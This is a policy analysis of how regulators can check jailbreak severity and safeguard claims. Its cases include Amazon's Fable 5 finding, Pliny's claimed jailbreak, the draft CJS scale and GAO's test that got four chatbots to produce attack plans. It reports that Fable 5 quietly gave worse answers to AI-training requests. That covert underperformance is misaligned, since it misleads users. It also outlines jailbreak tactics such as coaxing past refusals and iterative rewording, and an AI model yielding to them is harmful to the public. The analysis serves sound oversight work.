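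Low grades mean that the technique gets past the safeguard but produces little of value. If the graders disagree widely, the questions were probably too vague, and averaging the scores would only hide this.

### Why the baseline matters so much

Restricting a model prevents only the harm that attackers couldn't do by other means. Even a reproducible jailbreak may therefore matter little if a free model gives the same answers to anyone who asks, but it may justify suspending the model if no other tool gives similar results. Testers check this by giving the same material to other models that attackers can use, and to ordinary tools such as scanners.

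The comparison is fair only if every model gets the same help and the same number of attempts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strong model finds a certain flaw in 90% of attempts and a weak one in 5%. If the testers give the weak model 60 attempts, it has about a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once, and they can then truthfully report that both models "can find" it. But an attacker using the weak model would need 20 attempts on average. If an expert took half an hour to check each answer, checking would take ten hours, compared with a little over half an hour for the strong model. The gap would largely disappear if a script could check the answers.

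The difficulty of the flaws also matters. Suppose testers use 20 easy flaws and 20 hard ones. Both models find all the easy flaws, but the strong model finds 12 of the hard ones and the weak model finds two. The models would tie on a test with only the easy flaws.

This second problem limits what Anthropic's own comparison can show. The company reported that weaker models matched Fable 5 on the flaws and on the single exploit demonstration. It named eight models for the demonstration, five of them its own. If these results are right, the particular answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new.

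They don't show what the technique would do with harder targets. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. It says that Fable 5's safeguards keep it from offering such unique abilities, but Amazon's report called those safeguards into question. The gap between models can be large on demanding work. In its system card for a later generation, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the document's cyber tests.

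A complete check would therefore include trying Amazon's technique on flaws that the weaker models miss. Anthropic says its classifiers are meant to block searches for such flaws. If they did so even when Amazon's technique was used, Anthropic's conclusion would be much stronger. Its published account of the comparison doesn't mention such a test.

### Looking for an independent check of Anthropic's comparison

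No outside body appears to have published a rerun of Anthropic's comparison. The agreement from CAISI that Anthropic cites is about the strength of the safeguards, not what other models can do. Moussouris doesn't describe running any tests, and the other signatories of the June open letter relied on public descriptions of Amazon's report.

The best-known outside comparison of Fable 5 with its competitors is FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to see how much an attacker would have to spend to break their safeguards reliably. It could not reliably break Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reliably for less than $300 each. These results are useful evidence about safeguards, but FAR.AI did not test whether weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report.

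Some commentators already treat Anthropic's result as established. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article for security professionals, states that the company's testing "showed" the behavior was not unique to Fable 5. The claim may well be true, but the article's only evidence is Anthropic's announcement.

Checking the claim should be fairly easy. A tester with Amazon's material could do most of the work on the other models, without using Fable 5. Anyone can download Kimi K2.7, so that part of the test will remain possible even after the other companies retire their models. Some of the flaws in Amazon's material are already in the public catalogue, so sharing those with a tester would carry little risk. The tester would also need to know how many attempts Anthropic gave each model and what hints it provided. Until someone does this work, the regulator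 should treat the comparison as plausible but unconfirmed.

### The separate jailbreak claim from launch week

In another dispute over Fable 5, the two sides read the same output in opposite ways. Shortly after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for AI jailbreaks, announced on X that they had "liberated" the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted several screenshots and what they said was the model's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions.

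Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. According to the company, Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models. The classifiers that guard against the worst dangers run separately, so talking the model out of a refusal doesn't switch them off. SecurityWeek also quotes the company as saying that a wider review of recent usage found nobody had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

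The two sides disagree partly about facts that a tester could settle. Anthropic's server records should show which model wrote each answer, which screenshots can't do, especially for a product that passes some requests to another model. Blind graders could compare the chemistry answers with textbooks and search results to see whether they add anything. Neither side appears to have given an outside tester the material for these checks.

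They also disagree about what a jailbreak is. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Three weeks later, it defined jailbreaks more broadly, as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, which include training the model to refuse. By that definition, Pliny may have achieved a harmless jailbreak. The supposed system prompt matters less, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't regard their disclosure as a security risk.

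A regulator can avoid much of this argument by recording separately whether a technique gets past a safeguard and how dangerous the result is. Anthropic's proposed severity scale works roughly this way.

### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after Fable 5 returned. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so the company that reported the June weakness is helping write the rules for grading such reports. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

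Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other models. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if only some of the output works and the attacker needs expertise to tell which.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets and kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single flaw scores 0.
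- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack. This concerns skill at using language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

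If the capability gain is zero, graders stop scoring and rate the finding CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise, they add the four scores to get a provisional level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from the ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

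Graders may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic gives several possible reasons for raising it. One is that a technique, even a narrow or unreliable one, has uncovered a critical unknown flaw in widely used software. Another is that no fix will be available soon because the jailbreak relies on a fundamental ability of the model. The rule prevents a developer from arguing for a lower level after the scores are in, but it also gives the developer more reason to dispute the scores themselves, especially the one for capability gain.

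A jailbreak's severity grade can change even when the model's behavior does not. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, finding the flaw gave attackers a large advantage in December 2021 but gives them none today, so a jailbreak that gets a model to find it now rates only CJS-0.

A grade therefore needs a date and a list of the tools that the graders used for comparison. It can also fall even if the weakness hasn't been fixed. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of the better-protected model become less severe on this scale. The lower grades are reasonable for deciding whether to restrict one product, but reporting them as progress in security would be misleading, because the total danger to the public may have risen.

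### Scoring Amazon's finding twice

The table applies the draft to Amazon's finding twice, first assuming Anthropic's account is correct and then assuming an independent test contradicts it. The second case has no exact total because too little is known about the finding to score it precisely.

| Axis | If Anthropic's comparison is right | If weaker models can't match the result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because other models give attackers the same help | Above zero, and higher the more the output would speed up an expert |
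| Breadth | No score needed | Above zero for finding flaws, since the technique worked on several |
| Ease of weaponization | No score needed | Higher for the simple request, lower for the manual steps that followed |
| Discoverability | No score needed | Arguable while the report was confidential, and full once the wording was public |
| Provisional level | CJS-0 | At least CJS-1, and possibly much higher |

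The two scores differ on the first axis, capability gain. The other facts about the finding, including the simple request and the publicity it received, are the same in both columns, but they count only if the capability gain is above zero. The baseline comparison alone therefore decides whether the finding gets the lowest grade or a potentially serious one.

This can happen even if the comparison doesn't fail completely. According to Mitchell, a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires. If the weaker models found the same flaws only after many more attempts, graders could reasonably give Fable 5 a small capability gain. The other three scores would then count in full, so a small disagreement about the first score can change the total a lot.

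Breadth also depends on what the graders count. The technique found several flaws but produced only one exploit demonstration. A grader concerned with finding flaws would give it some points for breadth, but one concerned with exploits could give it zero.

Discoverability is hard to score for a different reason. On June 11, the technique was in a confidential report from a large company, which suggests a score of 0. But the scale also gives the full score to a technique so easy to find that it is effectively public, and this one was an ordinary request that programmers often make. Within days, Moussouris and the press had published the wording.

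Moussouris argued that the controls should be lifted because nobody could fix the behavior without weakening the model for defenders. But under the draft scale, the lack of a near-term fix can be a reason to raise the grade, so her argument helps Anthropic only if the capability gain is zero.

### Problems with the scale

Applying the cutoffs takes judgment. In its June 30 outline, Anthropic wrote that capability gain would be "low" if weaker models could reach the same capability. In the fuller draft, the distinction between low and zero is important because only a zero ends the scoring. Two honest graders could disagree about which score the same evidence supports. Developers could measure this disagreement by giving several outside panels the same set of past jailbreaks and publishing how often the panels agreed.

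New abilities are particularly hard to grade because they deserve a high score only if no other tool has them. In the Log4Shell example, Anthropic assumes that none does. In a real case, graders would have to search for rival tools under time pressure, and they could easily miss one or wrongly assume that one exists. Criminals and intelligence agencies may also have private tools that the graders never see. The grade should therefore come with a note on how thoroughly the graders searched.

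Resilient Cyber criticizes the scale for ignoring where the model is running. Jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than jailbreaking a model that can operate a company's production systems, even if the technique is the same. The article compares the draft to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and inspired Anthropic's proposal. US federal agencies long used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines, but the government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced those rules with a method that considers more context. A CVSS score doesn't show, for example, whether attackers are using a flaw. Regulators would make the same mistake if they tied a suspension automatically to a CJS level.

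The article also argues that a scale owned by the companies it grades will lack credibility, and that a better owner would be an organization such as OWASP, which develops software security standards and is working on its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author discloses being a founding member of that project. Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft are also represented there, so the move would reduce the developers' influence but not eliminate it.

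*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the NSA, reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, and then grade it. The grade would cover universality, depth, "unlocks" (how dangerous the released content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique). Depth is a useful addition because it distinguishes a technique that works for a single question from one that keeps working while a model carries out a long task on its own, as it might in a serious cyberattack.

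The CNAS plan has no rule that ends the grading early, so Amazon's finding could get a low grade for unlocks and a high one for diffusion, and officials would see both. That would give them more information than a CJS-0 alone, but it would make it easier to justify a strong response to a technique that is widely known but harmless.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the CJS effort but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models. They argue that developers gain by understating severity, because developers like to advertise how well their models withstand attack. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. The two write that companies dispute the severity of even established testers' findings. They describe their own experience and don't measure how often the companies are wrong.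 Testers also have some reason to rate their own discoveries as severe.

They want developers to publish grading rules detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and ideally to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. Such an appeal would suit the Amazon case well, because an expert could focus on the capability gain and rerun the baseline comparison. In the longer term, they propose a third-party clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by one standard and notify all the affected companies and the relevant government bodies.

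Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum followed in November with a broader industry proposal, a CVSS-style system that covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The forum's members include OpenAI, which Anthropic hadn't named as a partner on its own draft. If more developers agreed on a system, grades would be easier to compare between companies, but the forum is an industry group, so a regulator would still need outside testers to confirm the scores.

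## Testing a developer's claim that its safeguard works

After testers confirm a weakness, the developer will usually repair it and tell the regulator that the repair works. On June 30, 2026, the day the export controls on Fable 5 ended, Anthropic announced that its new classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The figure may well be right and is more useful than a general assurance, but Anthropic published it without the number of tests, the prompts or the rule for deciding what counted as a block. A regulator needs all three to know how much protection the figure represents.

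### What the percentage counts

A block rate is the share of testers' attempts that a safeguard stopped. Anthropic's engineers could have sent Amazon's exact wording to the model thousands of times, written hundreds of paraphrases, or asked Amazon's researchers to write some. Any of these procedures could produce a figure of 99%, but repeating the exact wording tests little more than whether the classifier recognizes one request. Paraphrases by outsiders are a better test because outsiders are less likely to share the classifier builders' assumptions about what an attack looks like.

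The test prompts also need to be separate from the training data. Developers train a classifier on examples of what it should block, and it will do well on test prompts that closely resemble those examples. The regulator should therefore ask whether the test prompts were written independently, preferably after training ended.

Testers can count blocks in several ways. The classifier may stop a request before the model answers, or cut off an answer halfway, when the user has already read something useful. Blocked requests to Fable 5 also go to the older Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Amazon's report. Someone who tries Amazon's technique today may therefore get much the same list of flaws from the weaker model, and Anthropic could still count the attempt as blocked. This makes sense if the aim is to withhold only what Fable 5 alone can do, but it would mislead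 a regulator who wants to know whether users can still get the flaws from Anthropic's product.

Testers will struggle to count how often a safeguard is triggered when users aren't told. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately worse answers, without notice, to users who wanted help training advanced language models. A tester can't easily distinguish these answers from ordinary bad ones. After an outcry, Anthropic began openly passing these users to Opus 4.8 instead. Fable 5 now notifies users when it blocks a request, so outsiders can at least count the notices.

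Anthropic adds that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. This is a separate claim, and experts would have to read the answers that get through to check it. Suppose the classifier misses nine attempts out of 1,000 and experts find all nine answers harmless. That is reassuring, but the sample is small. Even if 28% of such answers were harmful, there would be about a 5% chance that all nine were harmless.

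### How many tests are enough

If a classifier blocks all 300 attacks in a test, its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the classifier would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of blocking all 300, and a higher rate would make that result even less likely. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. The rule of three gives the same limit by dividing three by the number of attempts when a test produces no failures. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

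The table shows the limit for several possible results.

| Attacks sent | Failures | Block rate in the test | Highest failure rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 100% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 2 | 99.3% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 99.1% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 90 | 99.1% | 1.1% |

A developer could truthfully report any of these results as "over 99%". The perfect score in 100 attempts is weaker evidence than nine failures in 1,000, although it would look better in an announcement.

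These limits assume that the attacks are a random and independent sample of what real attackers will send. Suppose the 300 attacks consist of 30 different wordings, each sent ten times. If the classifier gives the same result each time it sees a wording, the testers have in effect run only 30 tests, and a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. Paraphrases that a language model produces in bulk can have a similar problem, since many may be near-copies. Testers can reveal such repetition by reporting results separately for each wording and each type of target.

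A larger test reduces uncertainty about known attacks, but no sample can represent techniques that nobody has invented yet. The regulator also needs to know how well the safeguard works against people looking for new attacks.

### What happens when attackers try again

An attacker who can make many attempts may get past a safeguard that fails only 1% of the time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance is about 10% for 10 attempts and 95% for 300.

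Real attempts are not independent, because sending the same words again usually gives the same result. In the extreme case, 1% of wordings always get past the classifier and the rest never do, so repeating a randomly chosen wording 100 times still gives an attacker only a 1% chance of success. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse and share it. The safeguard then fails every time for everyone who has that wording, even if it still blocks 99% of the developer's test set.

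Attackers also learn from being refused. Suppose their chance of success on each attempt starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after every ten blocked attempts. They would then have a 78% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts, compared with 39% if the chance per attempt had stayed at 1%. Within 100 attempts, their chance would be more than 99%.

If the developer suspends an account after 20 blocked requests, an attacker with a constant 1% chance of success per request gets through before the suspension only about 18% of the time, and would need five or six accounts on average to succeed. But innocent users trigger the classifier too. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests, a programmer who sends 1,000 of them a month will reach 20 flags.

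### The cost in harmless requests

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also flags 19,998 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only about 0.5% of the 20,097 flagged requests are harmful.

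A developer that announced it had stopped 20,000 dangerous requests would therefore be overstating the number by a factor of about 200. Staff reviewing the flagged conversations would read about 200 innocent ones for each harmful one. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.01%.

The false-positive rate can also be much higher for one group than it is overall. If coding makes up a tenth of all requests and every false positive falls on coding, a classifier with an overall rate of 2% blocks one in five harmless coding requests. Anthropic gives no figure for the extra false positives that its new classifier causes in coding and debugging.

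The missing figure matters because a developer can raise its block rate by blocking more of everything, and a classifier that stopped every request would score 100%. At launch, Fable 5 had a much larger safety margin than any earlier Claude model. Understanding AI judged its filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example of their strictness. The fallback to Opus 4.8 reduces the harm from overblocking, since users get a weaker model's answer instead of none. The switch makes little difference to someone fixing a simple error, but a defender searching for a subtle flaw may need the stronger model.

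A regulator can weigh the benefits and harms of a repair if it has both rates for the old and the new classifier. In an invented example, the repair raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%, and ten requests in a million use the reported technique. The new classifier would stop about ten more suspicious requests per million and about 10,000 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if each of the ten might lead to a serious attack. But if Anthropic is right that weaker models give the same answers, its repair may have inconvenienced many programmers without making the public much safer.

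### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed test measures how well a safeguard handles a list of attacks written in advance. It is cheap, and testers can repeat it exactly on each new version of the safeguard. In an adaptive test, testers watch how the safeguard responds and change their approach accordingly, as real attackers do. *Malicious Use of Generative AI*, an overview by the US Government Accountability Office, describes attacks that keep rewording a prompt and judging the results until one works. It also mentions researchers who said they got past a new system's safeguards one day after its release.

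Average scores from fixed tests can mislead because attackers target a safeguard's weakest point. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of attempts with each of nine techniques but only 50% with a tenth. Its average is 94%, but an attacker who discovers the tenth technique succeeds half the time. If the developer then fixes that gap so that the safeguard stops 99% of attempts with all ten techniques, attackers start looking for an eleventh.

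A repair may not block other techniques if developers trained the classifier on examples of only one. That training makes the classifier sensitive to features the examples share, such as a typical phrasing, and another technique may produce the same harmful answer without them. A classifier that detects the harmful answer itself should hold up better. Anthropic says its new classifier targets the behavior in Amazon's report, which suggests that it may work partly in this way. Testers could measure how far the protection extends beyond Amazon's technique by trying to get the same security work out of the model with other techniques.

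For an adaptive test, the developer first freezes the version being tested. The testers then get a set number of hours, log every attempt and record how long it takes to get a dangerous answer, which measures the effort needed to break the safeguard. For example, five testers might need a median of three hours to break the old safeguard, while five others need 30 hours for the new one. Each version needs different testers, because anyone who had already broken the old safeguard would have a head start on the new one. FAR.AI measured effort in dollars when it compared leading models' safeguards, which makes it easier to judge which attackers could afford to break them.

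An adaptive test usually has fewer testers than a fixed test has prompts, so its results are less statistically precise. If ten skilled testers each spend 40 hours trying to break a safeguard and all fail, the result is still compatible with up to 26% of similar testers succeeding. The best evidence combines a large fixed test, which measures precisely how often known attacks succeed, with an adaptive test, which shows how hard it is to find new attacks.

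Developers can continue adaptive testing after release by inviting the public to take part. Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Such a program can attract far more people than a red team. But a lack of submissions is weak evidence that the safeguard works unless the regulator knows how many people tried and for how long. Someone with a working technique may also prefer to keep it secret.

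### The GAO test of four chatbots

A test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok showed the difference between fixed and adaptive testing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the test, which investigators ran in spring 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan and without the companies' knowledge. GAO completed the report in October and published it on November 18.

GAO chose the four most-used chatbots and two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and labeled the results A to D, without revealing which chatbot each letter stood for. According to Brinsa's (2026) commentary on the report, *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began on free accounts and later paid for higher usage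 limits on Claude, Gemini and Grok. They would stop testing a chatbot once it produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

The investigators first tried prewritten prompts from the US standards agency NIST, the research organization MITRE and academic studies, but none got past the safeguards of any of the four chatbots. They then improvised follow-ups based on each chatbot's answers and got past the safeguards of all four. A test using only the prewritten prompts would therefore have missed these weaknesses.

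Within 12 hours, each chatbot produced information that GAO judged viable for planning an attack. All four proposed specific targets in a major US city, and three also suggested when to attack. The safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but techniques that GAO calls common defeated them. GAO did not publish the prompts or the dangerous details.

The investigators checked the quality of the answers more carefully than most jailbreak testers do. Brinsa reports that they consulted a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies, and visited some of the suggested locations. They found mistakes. In one case the roads were in the wrong place, and in another high walls would have made the targets hard to see (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). They did not build a device,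 and safety concerns and limited time kept them from verifying every step. "Viable" therefore means that someone could probably carry out a plan based on the information, not that the attack would necessarily succeed.

### What the GAO result can support

Four successes in four attempts are strong evidence that determined users could often get past these products' safeguards last spring. If the average success rate across the four had been below about 47%, there would have been less than a 5% chance of four successes. The test provides much less evidence about any single product. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators ran it only once on each chatbot. Nobody can use the results to rank the four chatbots, since they faced different scenarios and the published results are anonymous.

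The test also does not measure the new classifier on Fable 5. GAO ran it before Fable 5 came out and did not test whether the products would help with hacking. The developers have since changed their products.

It is hard to tell from the test how much the chatbots would add to what an attacker could do without them. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Its summary describes no control group of people planning the same attacks with a search engine. Such a group would have shown how much time the chatbots saved and whether their plans contained more or fewer mistakes than plans made without them.

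A safeguard's success rate depends on what the tester counts. OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. By that count, over 99% were acceptable. GAO judged the conversation as a whole and found that it had produced a viable plan. Both can be right, because three bad answers may be enough, and an attacker can assemble a plan from answers that each look acceptable alone. OpenAI had an interest in a low count, but even if outsiders agreed with it, a rate per response would not show how often users reach a dangerous goal.

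One company's breakdown of the results gives a very different impression of the safeguards. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that, according to GAO's Kevin Walsh, the company's representatives discussed more than 300 of the prompts with the agency. The representatives classed a third of the results as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as attempts to steer the user toward something less harmful. The company could report a refusal rate of 33%, or it could count the steering attempts too and say that its model resisted 67% of the time. A regulator comparing companies would have to make them all use the same definition and, preferably, count whole conversations.

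Anthropic objected to the comparison between models. According to Mascaro, it took the finding seriously and conceded that persistent testers can obtain harmful answers by lying about why they want them, but said it could not verify GAO's results. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked, though these may not have included everything Anthropic needed to repeat the test. A government test deserves the same scrutiny as a company's. GAO could give each developer the full transcripts of tests on its own models in confidence, without publishing instructions that attackers could use.

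Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said their products had improved since. Nobody can confirm these new mitigation claims from the spring results. GAO could test them by repeating its exercise on current versions, with fresh prompts and several runs per product. Brinsa also distinguishes the companies' promises from a repeat of the test.

A repeat test should also measure how quickly the developers react. Anthropic told GAO that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. In many products, one layer is a review of past conversations for signs of misuse. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the investigators' account after the testing ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history a day later. GAO could not tell whether the deletions were deliberate. Even if they were, a response the next day is too late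 to withhold a plan that took less than 12 hours to produce, though it might still help the developer alert the police before an attack.

### What CAISI and AISI found

Anthropic made public CAISI's judgment that the Fable 5 safeguards are "extraordinarily strong." This judgment counts for more than Anthropic's own opinion because CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the controls, and Anthropic would have taken a considerable risk by misquoting it. But the announcement does not describe what CAISI tried, how long it spent or how often it succeeded.

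The wording also limits what a regulator can conclude about the repair, because the praise covers both the old and the new safeguards. Amazon's researchers had got past the old ones with a simple request, so a safeguard can be "extraordinarily strong" in this sense and still have the kind of gap that led to the suspension. CAISI may have meant that the safeguards stop most serious attacks, which would be consistent with Amazon's finding. Anthropic does not attribute the 99% figure to CAISI, so the agency's approval does not confirm it.

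AISI had also worked on the Fable 5 safeguards before the launch. Anthropic says no tester found a universal jailbreak during that period. This doesn't contradict Amazon's finding, because testers looking for one method that unlocks everything can easily miss a small gap. Anyone who reports a failed search should therefore state what the testers were looking for.

Earlier work by AISI shows what kind of access helps in such a search. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI worked with the institute on the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, focusing on biological misuse, according to the news site CyberScoop. OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards, models without any guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its internal monitoring models. An unguarded model lets testers see the answer that a safeguard is supposed to withhold, so they can tell whether a jailbreak has released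 the dangerous information or only a vague substitute. Access to the monitoring models helps them find out which layer stopped an attempt, and so whether a product described as having several layers relies on one classifier to stop nearly everything.

This access also makes the test harsher than a real attack, because criminals normally cannot study a safeguard from the inside. A successful attack with inside access shows that a weakness exists, but outsiders might need far longer to find it. Testers can estimate how much longer by having a second team attack the public product without help.

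### What a usable claim states

A regulator can ask developers to state mitigation claims in a standard form. The table compares Anthropic's announcement with an invented example of a claim that a regulator could act on and an outsider could check.

| Item | Anthropic's June 30 announcement | An example of a usable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The specific technique in Amazon's report | Stops the named model from finding flaws that the listed weaker models miss, whatever the wording |
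| Test set | Not given | 1,000 different attacks using several techniques, which outside testers wrote after the developer froze the classifier |
| Sample size and result | "Over 99%", without a number of attempts | Six failures in 1,000, so a failure rate of at most about 1.2% at 95% confidence |
| Attacker effort | Successful jailbreaks are "very costly and high-effort", without a measurement | Five skilled testers spent 40 hours each, and one succeeded after 31 hours |
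| False positives | More frequent in routine coding and debugging, without a rate | 3% of 5,000 ordinary coding requests, up from 1% |
| Expiry | None | 90 days, or earlier if the developer changes the model or the classifier |

Scope affects the other entries the most. A claim about a single technique is easy to test but soon becomes less useful, because attackers can switch to another. A claim about a harmful result is more useful but takes longer to check. The developer should also define in advance what counts as a failure, including how it will treat partial answers and answers from a fallback model. Otherwise it can reclassify awkward results.

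In the example claim, the developer admits that one tester succeeded. A regulator might still accept the claim, because a perfect safeguard is probably impossible. The need for thirty-one hours of skilled work may deter a petty criminal, but a foreign intelligence service could easily put in that much work. The regulator has to decide which attackers it is worried about before it can judge whether the safeguard is good enough.

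A claim needs an expiry date because safeguards change often, sometimes for good reasons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules behind another Fable 5 classifier and retrained it to allow more harmless biology questions. Anthropic verified that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful content, but earlier measurements of the classifier no longer applied. The cyber classifier is likely to change in the same way, since Anthropic has promised to reduce its false positives. After each change, the developer would have to rerun the fixed test, which software can do in hours. A new adaptive test takes days or weeks of skilled work, so the regulator could reserve it for major changes, newly reported techniques and the old claim's expiry.

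## Testing by government bodies

A developer's claim about its own safeguard needs an outside test, and a government body is an obvious candidate to run it. Such a body has no models to sell, may hold classified information about attackers, and can in principle give every company's model the same test. The record of CAISI and AISI, the American and British testing bodies, suggests that each of these advantages is real but limited.

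### What a public tester can add

Government testers have no product to protect, so they lack the most obvious motive for slanting a result, but governments have other motives. They may want their own country's companies to win, or they may be customers. The NSA has a large role in the new American testing system. It also kept working with Anthropic after the defense secretary moved to take the company's models out of military use in March, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The UK government called AI central to its "mission of national renewal" in the same announcement that praised AISI's work. A regulator can ask how likely a public tester would have been to publish a result if the truth were different, just as it can with a rival company.

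Classified information helps most when testers compare a model with the tools attackers already have, because criminals and foreign intelligence services don't publish theirs. If a model writes a kind of exploit that no public tool can produce, a university laboratory would report a large gain for attackers. An intelligence analyst might know that one foreign service has had such a tool for years, so the model adds little to that service's abilities, though it could still help ordinary criminals. But the analyst usually can't share the evidence, so outsiders can't check the agency's conclusion.

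Testing every developer by one standard requires access to every developer's models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but a tester without legal powers needs the developer's consent to test a closed model before release or with its safeguards off. A government tester without those powers can therefore examine a foreign open-weight model in depth and publish whatever it finds, but it can test a domestic company's unreleased model only under an agreement that the company can decline to renew.

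### CAISI's agreements and publications

CAISI began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes its main work as evaluating models before release for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with major developers.

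The earlier agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading company. CAISI has since expanded its agreements, but the law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that companies can still choose when and how to engage with government review.

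CAISI publishes some of its results. In late 2024, it and AISI published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026, they published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. According to AISI's summary, Kimi K3 trails the leading closed American models in cyber ability. The public learned CAISI's view of Fable 5's safeguards only from Anthropic.

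One innocent explanation for this difference is that a developer might not share its next model with a tester that published everything it learned about an unreleased one. But whatever CAISI intends, the public hears more about the faults of foreign models than about those of American ones.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, a week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an order that set up a second route for government testing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't mention CAISI and gives NIST's director only a consulting role.

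The order then describes a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This first release is limited, and the public release may come later. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

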